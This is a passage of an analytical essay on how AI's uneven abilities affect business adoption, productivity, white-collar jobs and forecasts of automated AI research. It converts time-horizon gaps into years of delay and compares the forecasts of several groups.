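### What the figures show so far

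About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in December 2026. In computing and publishing the share is above 60%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that most firms use AI either not very intensively or not at all. JPMorgan estimates that AI covers 6% of US work hours but could in theory cover about two thirds, according to bdnews24's *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026).

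The overall figures mostly measure slow adoption, because a business that has never tried AI can't have run into its weaknesses. The difference between industries is better evidence of unevenness, since computing and publishing deal in code and text, where AI is strongest. JPMorgan's gap between 6% and two thirds reflects both slow adoption and unevenness. Training staff and connecting AI to a firm's systems take time, and "could cover" may also include tasks that AI can help with but not finish.

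Profits are harder to interpret. McKinsey reported in August that the share of surveyed companies seeing any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. AI models had improved greatly over the preceding year, so we would expect that share to have risen if poor ability were the main obstacle. The flat figure fits better with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that firms have to redesign their work before AI raises their profits. It also fits the possibility that models improved mostly at things that weren't holding companies back. A yes-or-no survey question can't distinguish between these explanations, and it would miss companies whose gains had grown from small to large. Competition can also pass the gains to customers, which keeps them out of profits.

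The investment boom has little to do with either cause. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without data centre construction. Construction alone has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. These gains come from spending money on AI rather than using it, so they would be the same if AI's abilities were perfectly even or the data centres went unused.

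The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were on course to spend about twice that in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and infer that investors are betting on a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. But Stephen Brown of Capital Economics says in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* that sustaining this spending would take $2 trillion in revenue for the major AI companies by the early 2030s, which he considers very unlikely.

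An economic transformation should eventually appear in productivity data. Furman sees signs of gains from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), a Stanford economist is more optimistic, arguing that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms are starting to collect the returns on earlier investment. This is the later part of a J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity, while firms spend time and money reorganising, and then raises it. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly has causes that predate generative AI.

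A J-curve makes these statistics a poor test, because low productivity growth now could mean either that AI's weak spots are holding firms back or that firms are still reorganising and will see gains later. Only firms that have finished reorganising could show which explanation is right, and there are few of them outside software.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate from the Burning Glass Institute (a labour research group) and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The gap comes from slower hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

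Losses in desk work and gains everywhere else fit an AI that is good with documents but bad at physical work. Slow adoption alone wouldn't explain that contrast. But the decline began in the spring of 2023, when AI could do far less office work than it can now and few firms used it, so something else must have started it. Overhiring during the pandemic and higher interest rates are plausible causes. The pre-pandemic trend may also have been too steep to last.

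Other studies find smaller effects. Carollo and colleagues see some impact on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations using records of how people use Claude. It finds that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the most exposed occupations, but detects no effect on the number of jobs. The fall was largest among low earners, which is odd if AI is replacing professional work.

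Ημέρα's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) also reports a Burning Glass Institute comparison of jobs with output. Employment in finance, insurance, information and professional services has fallen by about 2% since late 2022, while real output has risen by about 16%. Output per job has therefore risen by about 18%, or between 4% and 5% a year. If AI caused most of that rise, a fast change has already begun in the industries best suited to AI, even though it is hardly visible in the growth of the whole economy. But nobody has yet shown that AI was the main cause, and output per job also rises when firms move work abroad or to contractors.

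## How many years a delay could last

According to the delay argument, uneven ability postpones an intelligence explosion or an economic transformation "by years". A reasonable minimum for that is two years. A shorter delay would be smaller than the errors in the forecasts, since in the autumn of 2026 two sets of forecasters moved their dates earlier by about three years.

### Delay and calendar gap

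The delay is how much later an intelligence explosion would come than if AI were just as capable on average but equally good at everything. Forecasters usually estimate the time between two real-world milestones instead, such as AI that does all coding and AI that does all AI research. That gap is generally longer than the delay.

Suppose AI research consists of work that is easy to check and work that needs judgement, and AI takes over each kind once it can do tasks that take a person a month, or 160 hours. Today it can do 16-hour tasks of the easily checked kind but only half-hour tasks that need judgement, and both lengths double every seven months. AI then takes over the easily checked work in 23 months and the judgement work in 58, almost three years later. If AI were equally far along on both kinds, with the same average number of doublings left, it would take over both in 41 months.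 The unevenness therefore delays the full takeover by about a year and a half, or half the gap.

If judgement were one of ten equally important skills, and AI did 16-hour tasks in the other nine, the delay would be about two years and seven months, or 90% of the gap. A narrow weakness causes a longer delay than a broad one because a broad weakness lowers the AI's average ability more, so an AI with the same average but equal ability in every skill would also take longer.

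Nobody can observe the even world, and the published forecasts all concern the real one. They can still help set an upper limit on the delay, because in this simple model the delay is never longer than the calendar gap.

### Turning a gap in ability into time

If a skill is G times behind on time horizon, and its own horizon doubles every D months, it reaches the stronger skill's present level in

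log₂ G × D

months. The gaps of 33 and 41 times that Naam found between benchmarks and real research at OpenAI and Google are a little over five doublings. As Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out, even a 100-fold gap is only about seven.

| Gap in time horizon | Doublings | Wait at one doubling every 3.5 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
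| 5 times | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 2.3 years |
| 33 times | 5.0 | 18 months | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 41 times | 5.4 | 19 months | 3.1 years | 5.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 2.9 years | 5.8 years | 10 years |

The table includes the first row because OpenAI's figures at 50% success suggest a gap of only four or five times. The last row allows for work much further from software than AI research is. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

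The length of the delay depends more on the doubling time than on the exact gap. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months in its first dataset, which covered 2019 to 2025. Recent progress has been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates a doubling every 3.5 months, which falls between three months for models released in 2025 and four months for 2024 and 2025 together. Greenblatt's earlier estimates, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), were about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 before that.

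METR released its newest results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI is still improving exponentially at some skills, and gives a doubling time of four months on METR's earlier plot.

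*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by spring. In October, Benjamin Todd, who founded the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Most forecasters had expected a three-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April. The pace since then is harder to judge. METR warned in May that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

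#### How much the conversion can bear

The time horizons themselves are uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. Such an error would matter little for a three-year wait but a lot for an eight-month one. The doubling time could also change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

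A more basic problem is that equal steps on a chart may not be equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may take only more of the same work, but going from one-month to two-month tasks may take planning that short tasks don't require. In that case, a steady past rate of doubling would be a poor guide to how long later doublings would take.

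The conversion also assumes that the weak skill improves as fast as software skills do. METR's finding of similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, gives this some support. In OpenAI's data, which is the best evidence on real research, the length of task that agents could complete at a given low success rate doubled in less than seven months. But a Redwood Research author thought that research taste comes mostly from pretraining, which was improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If taste doubles every 7 to 10.5 months, a 33- to 41-fold gap would take three to nearly five years to close. The faster pretraining progress of 2026 would shorten that.

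With a gap of 33 to 41 times, the wait exceeds two years if the weak skill takes more than about four and a half months to double. With a gap of four or five times, it exceeds two years only if doubling takes more than ten to twelve months. The smaller gap is probably the better estimate for AI research as a whole, but the larger one may be more accurate for judgement.

For some kinds of judgement, we have no rate of improvement to extrapolate. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A skill with a score of zero could be one model generation from being useful or many, and we can't use a doubling time to estimate which.

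### Dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts repeatedly. Early in 2026 it expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In April its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved the median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

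Part of the April change came from a lower requirement. The forecasters had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and they cut this to one year. With their assumed doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, that change alone brings the date forward by six or seven months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

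The largest change came after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

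These dates come from several methods:

- Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- A fuller model, keeping only the runs that match METR's findings, gives February 2027.

All of them assume that AI's weak skills will keep improving on trend. The fuller model gives the earliest date partly because, in its median run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the NeurIPS test, where agents gave up on good ideas within hours, though those agents ran on older models. If AI's research taste is further behind than the fuller model assumes, the model's date is too early.

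The methods also rest on much the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of this was less than 4%. If Ord is right that Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of that speed-up, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so there would be little reason to move any dates.

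Other forecasters moved in the same direction but less far. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that even the people most worried about AI usually expect extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. OpenAI's goal of a supervised automated researcher by March 2028 also falls within this range.

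#### A much longer uneven period

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. But the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it ever arrives, is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with very good records at predicting world events, give median dates of 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for artificial general intelligence.

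| Forecast | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Calendar gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Autonomous coding, early 2030s | Superintelligence, 2034 | A few years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, likely in 2027 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, 35–65% chance before 2028 | Possibly months |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Eight-hour software tasks, 2030 | General intelligence, 2050 | 20 years |
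| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Eight-hour software tasks, 2028 | General intelligence, 2047 | 19 years |

The experts can't be thinking of general intelligence as the ability to do longer versions of the same tasks. At one doubling every seven months, an eight-hour task horizon would double 34 times in twenty years and reach about 72 million working years. The experts must expect progress to slow sharply, or expect some necessary abilities to depend on something other than task length. The AI Futures Project's forecasters treat the remaining abilities as part of the same trend. This difference accounts for most of the disagreement over how long AI will stay uneven.

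Richard Hanania, a commentator who regards AI as a normal technology, objects to extrapolating from such trends at all. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he prefers market indicators to the views of people in the industry, and cites Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real tasks. Market prices combine many people's judgements, but they also reflect how much of the gain AI companies can keep, so they are an indirect measure of when AI will learn a particular skill.

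A deliberate pause in AI development would also postpone all these milestones. But it would do so even if AI were equally good at everything, so the time it adds is not part of the delay caused by unevenness.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Todd finds that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

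Todd's own forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation of the proof could take several years.

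This record is a good reason to doubt forecasts of long waits for any skill that a test can score. It is much weaker evidence about other skills, because almost every forecast that proved too slow was about a benchmark, a mathematical problem or revenue. Forecasters did better on broad economic effects. Todd and most others expected that AI would not have had a large effect on output or employment by now, and it hasn't. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast for eight-hour software tasks was probably too slow, since Naam's estimate for the newest models is already almost nine hours. But that error doesn't show the panel is wrong about general intelligence.

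The AI 2027 scenario has been more accurate than most. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

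Yet in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. If both estimates are right, AI companies are getting more help from less capable models than the scenario assumed. We would expect this if people are good at compensating for AI's weaknesses.

### If people cover the weak task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) directly measured how much a better model helps when a person stays involved. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot, and a script's running time is easy to measure, so the result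 may not apply to choosing a research direction.

If people can cover for a weak skill in this way, a company doesn't have to wait the full three to five years that the skill might need. An intelligence explosion in the strict sense could begin earlier if the share of research that needs people keeps shrinking fast enough. The delay then depends mainly on how much the remaining human work slows everything else. It could be small if people spend an hour a day choosing between experiments that AI then runs, but close to the full three to five years if each choice takes weeks of discussion and people must approve every step.

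The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone only requires AI to be better than the best people working without AI, so an AI could reach it while still being worse than people at some part of research. A company with such an AI might still want to keep a few people for that part. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks can have almost no weaknesses left, so its arrival date depends more on whichever skills AI learns last.

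### Why the last tasks could take longest

AI companies automate the easiest tasks first, so the tasks that remain tend to be the ones where AI is furthest behind people, with the least data and the fewest reliable tests. If people's share of AI research halved every six months from 50% today, it would be about 3% after two years and 0.05% after five. But that calculation treats the last tasks as no harder to automate than the first. If AI's time horizon on one of them were 1,000 times too short, closing the gap would take almost three years even if the horizon doubled every 3.5 months, and almost six if it doubled every seven.

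AI may also improve more slowly at the last tasks it is weak at, because fewer people work on those weaknesses. A weakness that a human reviewer can make up for in ten minutes a week may not be worth fixing, so it could last for decades and cause almost no delay.

Full recursive self-improvement requires no human work, so it can't happen until AI can do the last essential task. An economy has many more tasks that are hard to automate than an AI company does, including physical ones where robots are far behind. But the economy can change enormously while people still do those tasks, as it did when tractors replaced most farm workers but some fruit was still picked by hand.
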